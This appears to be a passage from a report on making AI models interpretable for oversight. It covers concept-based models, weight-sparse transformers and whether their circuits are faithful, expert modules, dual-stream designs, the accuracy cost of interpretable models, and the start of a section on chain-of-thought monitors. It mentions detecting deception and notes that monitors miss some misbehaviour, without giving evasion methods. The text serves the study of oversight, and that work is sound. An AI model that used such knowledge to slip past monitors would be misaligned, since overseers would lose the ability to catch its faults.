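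Madsen and colleagues accept this and confine their guarantee to three questions: which parts of the input mattered, which concepts contributed to the output, and which training texts resemble it. This limit is reasonable and more precise than most. How much the guarantee helps overseers depends on whether they need answers to those questions.

The named concepts are mostly topics. If the model recommends the wrong dose for a child, it may help to know that "pharmacology" and "paediatrics" contributed, but a doctor couldn't tell from them whether the model misread the child's weight or made an arithmetic mistake. Someone worried about deception can use only the eight categories related to alignment and whatever they can find among the unknown concepts.

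The paper defines an input word's importance as the change in the logit when that word is masked. It measures importance with integrated gradients, which can give a different number, as it did for the spam filter. But Steerling-8B saw masked words throughout its training, so an overseer can mask the child's weight in the prompt, run the model again and take the result seriously.

The answers about training texts are the easiest to misread. *Alignment Without Retraining* describes tracing an output to the documents that "shaped" it, and the release announcement mentions the training data that "drove" it, but the paper claims only similarity. The software searches the 11 billion chunks for those whose representations are closest to the output's. A chunk can be close because it covers the same subject, even if it contradicts the output, and deleting it might change nothing if the model learned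 the same thing from many other pages. The representations in the index also come from a different model, so a small network must translate Steerling-8B's hidden states before the search.

Guide Labs describes itself as "a product-focused research company" and offers Steerling-8B to users through its own platform. It built the model and the concept library, and chose the measures on which both do well. To its credit, it also reports failures, including the steering problems and the damage from masking. It has published the model's parameters, so outsiders can calculate how much of a typical logit comes from known concepts alone.

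## Can a network's connections be made simple enough to follow?

Steerling-8B has names for the concepts that feed its final scores, but not for anything in the 32 layers before them. A designer could instead constrain the connections throughout a network, so that each behaviour uses few of them and a person can follow it from input to output. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, the survey published at the ACL 2026 conference, sorts interpretable designs into five families, and these constraints fall into three of them:

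| Family | What the designer arranges | A design that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Parts compute functions that people can read | A plain weighted sum |
| Concept alignment | Parts match human concepts | Steerling-8B |
| Representational decomposability | The hidden state splits into components with different roles | Separate streams for tokens and context |
| Explicit modularization | Different modules handle different inputs | Expert modules |
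| Latent sparsity induction | Few parts are active or connected | Weight-sparse transformers |

### Forcing most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron in a feed-forward block reads from every number in the hidden state, so explaining one neuron can mean examining thousands of connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero, so most of the connections don't exist. (The survey's first author is a different Gao.) The team hoped that neurons with few connections would have less room for superposition.

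Deleting the small weights from a finished network usually won't do. The spam filter's first layer has the weights 1, −2, −1 and 2. If we keep only the larger half, the two that remain both belong to "known sender", and the filter ignores links completely. The network has to learn to manage with few connections, so the team applied the constraint during training:

1. Start with all the weights available.
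2. After each training update, keep the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
3. Keep fewer and fewer weights over the first half of training, until the model reaches its target.

A weight that is zero still receives updates, and it returns if an update makes it large enough to displace another weight. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The team also zeroed about three quarters of the activations at each point in the network. They trained the models only on Python code.

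### Finding the circuit for a task

To see whether this made the models easier to follow, the team wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. They then pruned the model to find the smallest circuit that could do each task. A circuit consists of nodes and the nonzero weights between them, called edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads or writes one number in the residual stream.

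Pruning gives each node a switch. It then trains the switches, but not the model, to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets the price of a node. When a switch is off, the node stays at its average activation over the training text, so it carries no information about the current input. The target loss was usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 86% for the right continuation.

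The team tested whether each circuit was sufficient by freezing everything outside it and checking whether the model could still do the task. To test whether the circuit was necessary, they froze only the circuit and checked whether the model failed. A circuit in an ordinary model might pass the first test and fail the second, because other parts of the model can take over. The sparse models' circuits passed both, and freezing them sharply reduced performance.

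At the same task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Some of this gap probably comes from measuring size by counting edges. Pruning removes nodes, and in a dense model nearly every remaining pair of neighbouring nodes has an edge between them. But a person tracing the circuit would have to follow those edges too.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

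In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. Suppose the model has read `print("hello there` and has to choose the closing mark. It reads the bracket and the opening mark as one token, `("`. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the circuit in four steps:

1. The opening token writes to one residual channel if its mark is single and to another if it is double.
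2. The first feed-forward block turns these into two neurons. The detector is positive for either mark. The classifier is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the detector to decide where to look, and copies the classifier's value from there to the last token.
4. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

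With invented numbers, the attention step might look like this:

| Token | Detector | Classifier | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `("` | 1 | 1 | 98% |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| `there` | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head weights the classifier's values by its attention and adds them up to get 0.98, so the model closes the string with a double quotation mark. If the string had opened with a single mark, the result would have been −0.98.

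The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It is almost as easy to read as the spam filter, but it belongs to a network that can also write other Python. The detector, the classifier and the two attention channels have 41 edges in all, so the other 32 connect to parts of the network that this task doesn't use. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the rest of the training text.

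The circuit that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two is messier, but it gives a better test of understanding. The model marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and closes with two brackets if the average is high enough. If the threshold were 0.15, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens would average 0.2, and the model would correctly use two brackets. If the list ran to 40 tokens, the average would drop to 0.05, and the model should close it with only one. The team predicted this failure from the circuit and then observed it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists.

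So an engineer who understood this circuit could have predicted a fault before any user reported it. But the six channels in the explanation have 283 edges, and parts the team left out for simplicity have another 1,217. The team chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They thought this one would be hard to trace for anyone who didn't already know the task.

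### Does the circuit show what the full model does?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple English stories. On two of the three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

One of these tasks was to continue a sentence such as "when Leo smiled," with "he" or "she". Drori then tried pruning for a nonsense version, in which the next word should be "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. No model had learned to do this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about ten nodes for choosing "he" or "she". Deleting chosen parts of a large network may therefore leave a circuit that does something the network never did.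 The necessity test offers some protection, since a model that can't do a task can't get worse at it.

A pruned circuit may not work the same way inside the full model. One node in Drori's circuits responded to female names after pruning, but in the original model it had responded to male names. Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged", where the next word should be "him". Pruning used only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender. This shortcut always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it wasn't relying on the shortcut, but many of the pruned circuits were. An overseer who trusted one of those circuits would have expected failures that the full model doesn't have.

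Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's version also set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing the nodes at their average activations but may have made the circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard, in which a researcher can replace an irrelevant node's activation with any value it normally takes without hurting performance.

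Some evidence also suggests that sparse connections don't guarantee simple computation. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning an image-recognition transformer made its weights, but not its computation, more modular.

### Sparsity, size and cost

The OpenAI team measured capability by how well a model predicted code, and interpretability by average circuit size. Each of these changes moved the two measures:

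| Change | Capability | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer nonzero weights, same total size | Worse | Smaller |
| Wider model, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| More training text | Better | Usually larger |

The second row is the most encouraging, because a designer can improve both capability and circuit size by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. At a given model size, a designer can choose how much capability to give up for smaller circuits by changing the number of nonzero weights.

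Circuit size is only one of the things that make a network readable. The team also tried replacing each node's activation with one of two values, so that explaining a node would only require stating when it was on. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally tolerated this better, which is the opposite of the result for circuit size. Some nodes need more than two values. For example, the one that tracks brackets has to distinguish between no list, a flat list and a nested list.

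The improvement has not extended to large models. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes this as a challenge. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses over a thousand times that many parameters for each token.

The other obstacle is computing power. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it to train and run as dense models of similar ability. AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't fit into blocks. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second with solid blocks and only about 60 trillion by other means. Better software would help, but the team concluded that sparse networks can't match the efficiency of dense ones even on specialised hardware. In *The difference between activation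 sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao refers to a "terrible cost" and says he accepts having to train new models because the circuits come out so clean.

### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

If sparse models take too much compute to use, they might still help explain dense ones. The OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention and feed-forward block. One half of each bridge translates dense activations into sparse ones, and the other half translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation and good text prediction when one model starts the computation and the other finishes it.

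The researchers could then find a readable node in the sparse model and use the bridge to change the dense one. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value for a single mark, and translated that change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They also changed a channel that tracked whether a line began with a word like "while", which made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, though the effect was weaker.

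The experiments used two hand-picked nodes in a four-layer model, and the team calls the results preliminary. A bridge is a trained map, and such maps can control a network through directions it hardly uses, as happened with the parasite features. The experiments show that the sparse model's concepts can steer the dense model, but not that the dense model follows the same steps to choose a quotation mark. The team suggests training a bridged model on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. This would take less work than trying to explain everything.

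### Describing one weight at a time

Finding circuits requires somebody to choose a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, started from single weights in the feed-forward blocks and asked when each one matters across all the text a model trained on:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most.
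2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short Python functions that try to pick them out. One might be "the current word is *import* or *from*".
3. Score each function and keep the best.
4. Test it on new text.

Suppose removing a weight raises the model's loss by 10 units. If restoring the weight only where the function applies undoes 9 of those units, the function's recovery is 90%. If restoring it only where the function doesn't apply undoes 2, the function's inverse is 20%. The score is the lower of the recovery and 100% minus the inverse, so here it is 80%, which is above the 75% needed to pass. Functions that apply to more than half the text don't count, because a function that applied everywhere would get a perfect score without explaining anything.

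The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because it requires a reliably good average over ten separate samples of new text:

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
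| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture and training text. The share of nonzero weights that pass the strict test is about six times as high in the sparse one. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects pass. Changing the language model that writes the functions shifts the percentages by up to about 30 points but doesn't change the order of the four models.

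Most of the nonzero weights still have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have a reliable description, but they include the zeros, which make up 98–99% of the total. Knowing where the zeros are rules out connections, but it doesn't explain the ones that remain.

In one case the descriptions combined well. A neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate descriptions, such as one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Together they describe the neuron more exactly than "detects digits". But the functions only describe when a weight matters, not what it does, and they rarely cover more than two or three neighbouring tokens. None of them could express "inside an open string", so someone with a perfect list of them might still not realise that the model matches quotation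 marks.

### Expert modules

A mixture of experts is already sparse in a different sense, since its router sends each token to only a few subnetworks, called experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well single neurons in ordinary models of this kind could detect 58 known concepts. Neurons in experts did better than neurons in dense models, especially where the router used a smaller share of the experts. The paper describes many experts as narrow specialists, such as one that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

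Their method somewhat favored the experts. They tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting, as inneratom-ai found. They also used the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gave models with more experts more chances to do well.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, designed a model called MoE-X with readability in mind. Its experts use ReLU, so many of their neurons are at exactly zero, and its router prefers the experts that will have the fewest active neurons. Running every expert to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates the number from a summary of each expert's weights:

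active neurons ≈ D × Φ(μ/σ)

Here D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and σ are the estimated mean and spread of their inputs, and Φ gives the chance that a neuron's input is above zero. With 2,048 neurons, a mean of −1 and a spread of 1, the estimate is about 325.

The researchers trained models on chess games, where they knew the position of every piece. "Coverage" measures how well the best single feature detects each fact about the board, and "reconstruction" measures how well the features together recover the board:

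| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense (GPT-2 design) | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Using experts produced almost all of the gain in coverage and a little over half of the gain in reconstruction. Most of the remaining gain in reconstruction came from ReLU, and the special router added little. In models trained on ordinary text, a language model could describe the features of the smaller MoE-X about as well as those of a sparse autoencoder, and the features of a larger version somewhat better.

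These tests show that the board can be read from the features, but they don't show how the model gets from the board to a move. Within one layer, combining experts is simple because the output is a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. The next layer works on that sum. With two of eight experts active, a layer has 28 possible pairs, and with experts in all eight layers, the model has about 380 billion possible routes. Yang and colleagues did not test whether descriptions of individual features could predict what happens along a route.

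### Separate streams

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), the constraint applies to the residual stream. In an ordinary transformer, it's hard to tell afterwards which block contributed what to this running total. Kerce and Fox split the total in two:

x = x_t + x_e

Only attention can write to the token stream, x_t, which starts as the token embeddings. Only feed-forward blocks can write to the context stream, x_e, which starts at zero. The content that attention copies from one position to another comes from the token stream. In a stricter version, the token stream never changes, so attention always copies content from the original tokens.

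The design also limits how attention heads mix their results. In the recommended version, it multiplies a head's content by a single number when passing it to another head. With six heads, a person can read all the connections for one mixing step in a table of 36 numbers, whereas an ordinary layer of this width would need 266,256.

The models had up to 29 million parameters and were trained on primary-school teaching materials. The restricted mixing raised the loss by 2.5%, and separating the streams raised it by about 3% in another experiment. Without any mixing between heads, individual heads seemed to specialise more. One head picked out the word that a pronoun referred to in 48% of cases, compared with 25–30% for heads in the version with unrestricted mixing.

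To check that the streams do different jobs, Kerce and Fox deleted each one in a trained model. The loss rose by 36% without the token stream and by 9.5% without the context stream. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because attention gets its content only from the token stream, so deleting that stream was bound to raise the loss a lot. They also sharpened the attention until each position attended almost entirely to one token. The models still worked, and Kerce and Fox took this as a sign that the models had learned discrete algorithms. The version with unrestricted mixing still worked too, so this doesn't show that the restrictions helped.

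The streams also interact more than their names suggest. Attention uses both to determine which positions to read from, so the context stream affects what enters the token stream. The feed-forward blocks also read both streams and could copy a token's identity into the context stream. An overseer can therefore tell from the stream which kind of block wrote something, but not what it means.

The tables of connections between heads are easy to read, but the connections are not weak. The largest weights grew from about 1 in the first layer to about 3.5 in the last, and one head became a hub that exchanged information with many others. Simon's near-decomposability requires weak links between parts, so understanding a head in a later layer would probably require understanding several others first. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that explaining why attention selects a token, and what the feed-forward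 blocks do with it, would take further analysis.

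## Does interpretable structure cost performance?

The common claim that interpretability reduces performance can mean several things, which is partly why results on it differ so much. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. In the HiBRIDGE study, giving a robot a hierarchy of decisions did not reduce predictive accuracy.

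To make it exact, we can choose a measure of complexity, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, and set a limit c on it. The price of that limit is

price(c) = lowest error with complexity of at most c − lowest error with any complexity

Restricting the choice to interpretable models can't improve the best possible fit to the training data, because every interpretable model is also in the unrestricted set. The best interpretable model may still fit the training data equally well, and it may even do better on new data, since the restriction can stop a model from memorising chance patterns in the training data. The disagreement is therefore about how much the restriction usually reduces performance.

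That depends on how we measure complexity. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas use three measures for models of tabular data: how few inputs the model uses, how few of them interact, and how few have effects that change direction (such as a risk that falls with age and then rises). The tree with 7 leaves from earlier uses at most six inputs, but they interact. The linear model with 10,000 inputs has no interactions or changes of direction, so each model is more interpretable than the other by at least one measure. *The Price of Interpretability*, a 2019 paper, notes that many definitions of interpretability have a "know it when you see it" aspect, which makes interpretability hard to quantify.

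The performance axis is ambiguous too. It could measure accuracy on a fixed dataset, accuracy for a given amount of computing power, or accuracy after a team has had time to find and fix faults in its data.

### Breiman's conflict and Rudin's reply

The statistician Breiman (2001) made an influential early version of the claim in *Statistical Modeling*. He observed that the models that predicted best were also the hardest to understand, and he called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy "Occam". He still favored the more accurate models, because he thought the point of a model is to provide reliable information and that a complicated model can do that too.

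Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She accepts that some applications might need an opaque model, but says she has not come across one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the US military's research agency, that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises but has no units on either axis and no data behind it. She also doubts it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability.

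One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but on records from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as a rule that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. COMPAS may be a weak comparison, since experts designed it by hand and it is opaque mainly because its formula is a trade secret. But Rudin also reports that standard machine-learning methods do no better than interpretable ones at this task.

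She also argues against keeping the opaque model and explaining it afterwards. If an explanation matched the model completely, people could use the explanation instead. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong 10% of the time, nobody knows which 10%. This argument is convincing against an explanation meant to stand in for a whole model. It is weaker against a narrower explanation, such as a circuit for closing quotation marks, which only has to be right about that behavior.

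### Many models that fit about equally well

Rudin also gives a technical reason to expect accurate models that people can understand. Breiman had used the name "Rashomon", after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events, for the fact that many different models can fit the same data well. The Rashomon set is the set of models that are nearly as good as the best one:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

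Here F is the set of models under consideration, L is the error, f* is the best model and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept.

Suppose a clinic has records of 200 patients and wants to predict who will miss their next appointment. It knows whether each patient missed the last one, whether they are under 30 and whether they live far away. This divides the patients into eight groups, which we can make 25 each for simplicity. The table shows how many in each group missed the next appointment:

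| Patients | Missed the last one | Attended the last one |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30, far away | 18 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Under 30, nearby | 12 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| 30 or over, far away | 16 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| 30 or over, nearby | 15 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

A rule predicts yes or no for each group, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The most accurate one predicts the majority outcome in every group and gets 71 patients wrong, an error of 35.5%. Oddly, for people under 30 who live nearby, it predicts the opposite of what they did last time. The rule "anyone who missed the last appointment will miss the next" gets 73 patients wrong, or 36.5%. If ε is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains four rules, including these two.

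The odd rule is ahead by only two patients, which could easily be chance, so the clinic probably loses nothing by using the simple one. With 20,000 patients and the same proportions, the odd rule would be ahead by 200, and the clinic would have more reason to take it seriously.

Rudin argues that because real datasets are finite, they often allow a large and varied set of good models, and that such a set probably includes some simple ones. But if attendance depended on a complicated combination of 50 facts, the set might contain millions of rules and no short ones. Rudin offers the argument as a reason to look for a simple model and doesn't claim that it proves one exists.

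Finding it can also be hard. With ten yes-or-no facts instead of three, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules, a number with 309 digits. One method that Rudin describes, CORELS, looks for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS uses theorems to skip most of the possible rule lists, and it found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute. Rudin and her colleagues used it to get the three-part rule above.

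### How large is the price on tables?

Tables are the best place to look for accurate, readable models, because columns such as "age" already have meanings. The strongest readable competitors are usually additive models, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

In a generalized additive model that predicts medical risk, a doctor can look at the curve for age and see how much each year adds to the predicted risk. Explainable Boosting Machines (EBMs) are a modern version of these models that can also include terms for a few pairs of interacting inputs.

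Older evidence mostly supports Rudin. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, though this advantage shrank over time. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, tested seven kinds of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and concluded that there was no strict trade-off. The choice among additive models may also matter little for accuracy. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), the top four fitting methods had average scores within 0.2% of each other on ten datasets, which looks a lot like a Rashomon set.

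Since then, opaque models have improved. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up a continuously updated leaderboard based on 51 real-world datasets, each with between 500 and 250,000 training examples. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected chance of winning on a given dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

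A lead of 400 points therefore means winning about 91% of the time. The ratings below come from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, who give the full leaderboard as of the end of October 2026. The last column is a rough conversion of another of their measures, the average percentage by which the best model on each dataset beats the model in question:

| Model | Type | Elo | Chance of beating the EBM | Error, if the best model's is 10 |
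|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model | 1,957 | 98% | 10.5 |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 78% | 11.8 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 71% | 12.1 |
| EBM | Additive | 1,254 | – | 12.6 |
| Linear model | Linear | 988 | 18% | 15.1 |

Boosted trees are large collections of decision trees, in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tabular foundation model is a network trained on a great many other tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without retraining.

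The EBM loses to LightGBM more often than not, but its typical error is only about 4% higher. With default settings the two are almost level, at 1,192 for the EBM and 1,184 for LightGBM. So Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the opaque models that were standard when she made it. The EBM's error is about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's, so using an additive model now means giving up more accuracy, because the alternatives have improved.

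The EBM's rating also slightly overstates how well a single EBM performs. Like the other models in the table except Kumo-Tabular, the rated EBM is a blend of several tuned versions, which is harder to read than a single one. The best single configuration is rated 1,220.

Additive models do better on small tables. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, ranked six models on regression datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 columns. Their explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of additive model, had an average rank of 2.3, behind the foundation model TabPFN (1.6) but ahead of XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program (3.3). A single decision tree came last (4.8). The EBM benefited from TabPFN, which the researchers used to choose which inputs should interact. This is an attractive way to use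 an opaque model, since people can inspect the resulting EBM without trusting TabPFN.

The low rank for a single tree suggests that how much performance is lost depends heavily on the choice of interpretable model. In the leaderboard, the gap between the linear model and the EBM is much larger than the gap between the EBM and LightGBM. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, limiting decision trees to six questions in a row. EBMs and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) did best at predicting numbers, and linear models were near the bottom. For yes-or-no predictions, the performance of most methods overlapped so much that there was no stable ranking. A small tree may be adequate for those predictions, though the study included no opaque models for comparison.

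### Why pixels and words are harder

The case for additive models is much weaker for images. For example, to detect an edge in a picture with only two pixels, each dark or light, a model has to tell whether the pixels differ. An additive model scores each pixel separately and adds the scores. Dark-light and light-dark have an edge, while dark-dark and light-light don't. In each of these pairs, each pixel is dark once and light once, so both pairs have the same total score. The model therefore can't score both edges higher than both non-edges, whatever scores it learns for the pixels.

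Adding an interaction between the two pixels solves the problem. But a picture with a million pixels has about 500 billion pairs, and recognising a dog requires interactions among far more than two pixels. Individual pixels also don't have stable meanings. If the dog moves slightly to the left, thousands of pixels change even though it is the same dog. Text has the same difficulty, since "good" is evidence of a positive review in "a good film" and of a negative one in "not a good film".

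Decision trees can represent interactions between inputs, but each split tests only one input. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) argues that this stops them from outperforming neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. A neural network first learns its own features, and any interpretable structure has to apply to those.

The Rashomon argument still applies to language models. Different companies train different models that perform about equally well, so there are clearly many good ones. But the only ones found so far are huge networks.

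Rudin thinks interpretable models are possible even for images. She describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical parts from training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were based on, though harder to train. A person can see which comparisons led to the answer, but a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, and that computation is as opaque as before.

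Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer of a foundation model for tables so that every prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the training data. They report performance on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. An overseer can see which training examples counted most towards a prediction, but not why the earlier layers represent them as similar to the new case.

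Both designs lose little performance, partly because they leave most of the network unchanged. Steerling-8B's concept module is also a small part of the model, at the end of a long computation. Weight-sparse transformers constrain every layer and lose far more performance. There are too few examples to be sure, but the loss seems to depend a lot on how much of the computation has to be readable.

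### Four different costs

People often treat the price of interpretability as a loss of accuracy, but a developer can pay it in other ways.

Most experiments measure the drop in accuracy at equal compute. Guide Labs found that this drop did not grow for concept models over the range it tested. Kerce and Fox's restricted connections raised the loss by 2.5%, and HiBRIDGE's hierarchy did not measurably reduce performance.

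A developer may instead use more compute to reach equal accuracy. The same gap can look much larger when measured this way. In Guide Labs' experiments, the loss of ordinary left-to-right models fell in proportion to C^(−0.06), where C is compute. On that curve, a developer would need 1.05^(1/0.06), or about 2.3, times as much compute to make up for a loss that is 5% higher. Weight-sparse transformers also need extra compute to reach equal accuracy. Billa and colleagues found a milder version, in which methods that search explicitly for a sparse model take significantly longer to train. They call this an "interpretability tax".

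Labelling and engineering take people's time as well as compute. Guide Labs had to build its concept library before it could train Steerling-8B, and Hill and colleagues developed Concept Splitting to avoid some of this work. For tabular data, Rudin says that a subject expert has to decide what "interpretable" should mean for each application, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build an interpretable model. She thinks the effort is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, where a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

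Restricting the concepts a model may use can stop it from using something it would otherwise have learned. For example, Guide Labs' small model without a residual did worse at everyday reasoning. This loss might matter more as models improve. The small transformer that learned modular addition used a method nobody had thought to look for, and a model restricted to concepts people had already named might not have learned it. Allowing unnamed concepts reduces this loss, but then somebody has to work out what those concepts mean.

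We can't infer much about frontier models, the most capable ones, from these results. Steerling-8B is the largest model tested, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 350 times as many parameters. The weight-sparse transformers and HiBRIDGE perform much narrower tasks than frontier models. The most useful experiment would be to train a frontier model twice with the same data and compute, once with interpretable structure and once without. No developer has published such a comparison, so the performance loss at that scale could be negligible or prohibitive.

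### Would developers pay a small price?

Even a small loss in performance may be too much for a company with competitors, as the table of Elo ratings shows. The EBM's typical error is only about 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's, but it loses 98% of the time because Kumo-Tabular is ahead on nearly every dataset. If customers choose whichever model performs better, a company whose model is slightly worse can lose almost all of them.

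The developer that builds an interpretable model bears the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose two developers each earn 5 if both sell opaque models and 6 if both sell interpretable ones, because fewer accidents more than make up for the cost. If only one sells an interpretable model, it earns 2 and its rival earns 8. Each developer earns more by selling an opaque model whatever the other does, so both sell opaque models and earn 5 instead of 6.

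Regulation could change these incentives. Rudin discusses banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. This would cover COMPAS, if she is right about the three-part rule. But it would do nothing when the opaque model is slightly better, which is the case that competition makes difficult. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Customers could then at least see how much accuracy they gain by accepting a model they can't check.

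The strongest reply to the competition argument is that understanding a model can help improve its performance. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy data that included repair tickets and accounting records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by examining what the models had learned to find faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from, then trying again. The most accurate models at the end were sparse and used meaningful inputs.

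Benchmarks can also overstate how good an opaque model is. Rudin mentions a network for reading chest X-rays that was picking up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the X-ray machine, not the patient. A model like this can score well in testing and then do much worse at a hospital with different equipment. Simple models also leave less room for human error because they need fewer inputs. If people get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

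These are good reasons to build an interpretable model, but not necessarily to sell one. A competitor could use a readable model to find the faults in its data, then train an opaque model on the corrected data and get the opaque model's higher accuracy as well. The competitor would still have trouble with faults that appear only after release, which are easier to trace in a readable model. A company that has to pay for those faults has a reason to accept slightly lower accuracy, but it has much less reason to if patients or defendants bear the harm instead.

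## Can overseers rely on the reasoning a model writes down?

Developers may have to give up some performance to make a model's inner structure readable, but many large language models already write out readable reasoning before they answer, because it helps them solve harder problems. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, is an intermediate level between question and answer, rather like the sub-scores between a ship's sensor readings and its overall rating. An overseer can read it without a probe or a sparse autoencoder. People can't keep up with the amount of text, so developers often have a second language model, called a monitor, check it for signs of trouble.

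*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in monitoring the reasoning that models write down. It also warned that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that developers' later decisions could make it less useful. Both warnings look right at the end of 2026.

### When the text has to carry the computation

In an ordinary transformer, each layer can use results from lower layers, at the same or earlier positions in the text, but not from higher layers. A result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model writes a token, which then becomes part of the input.

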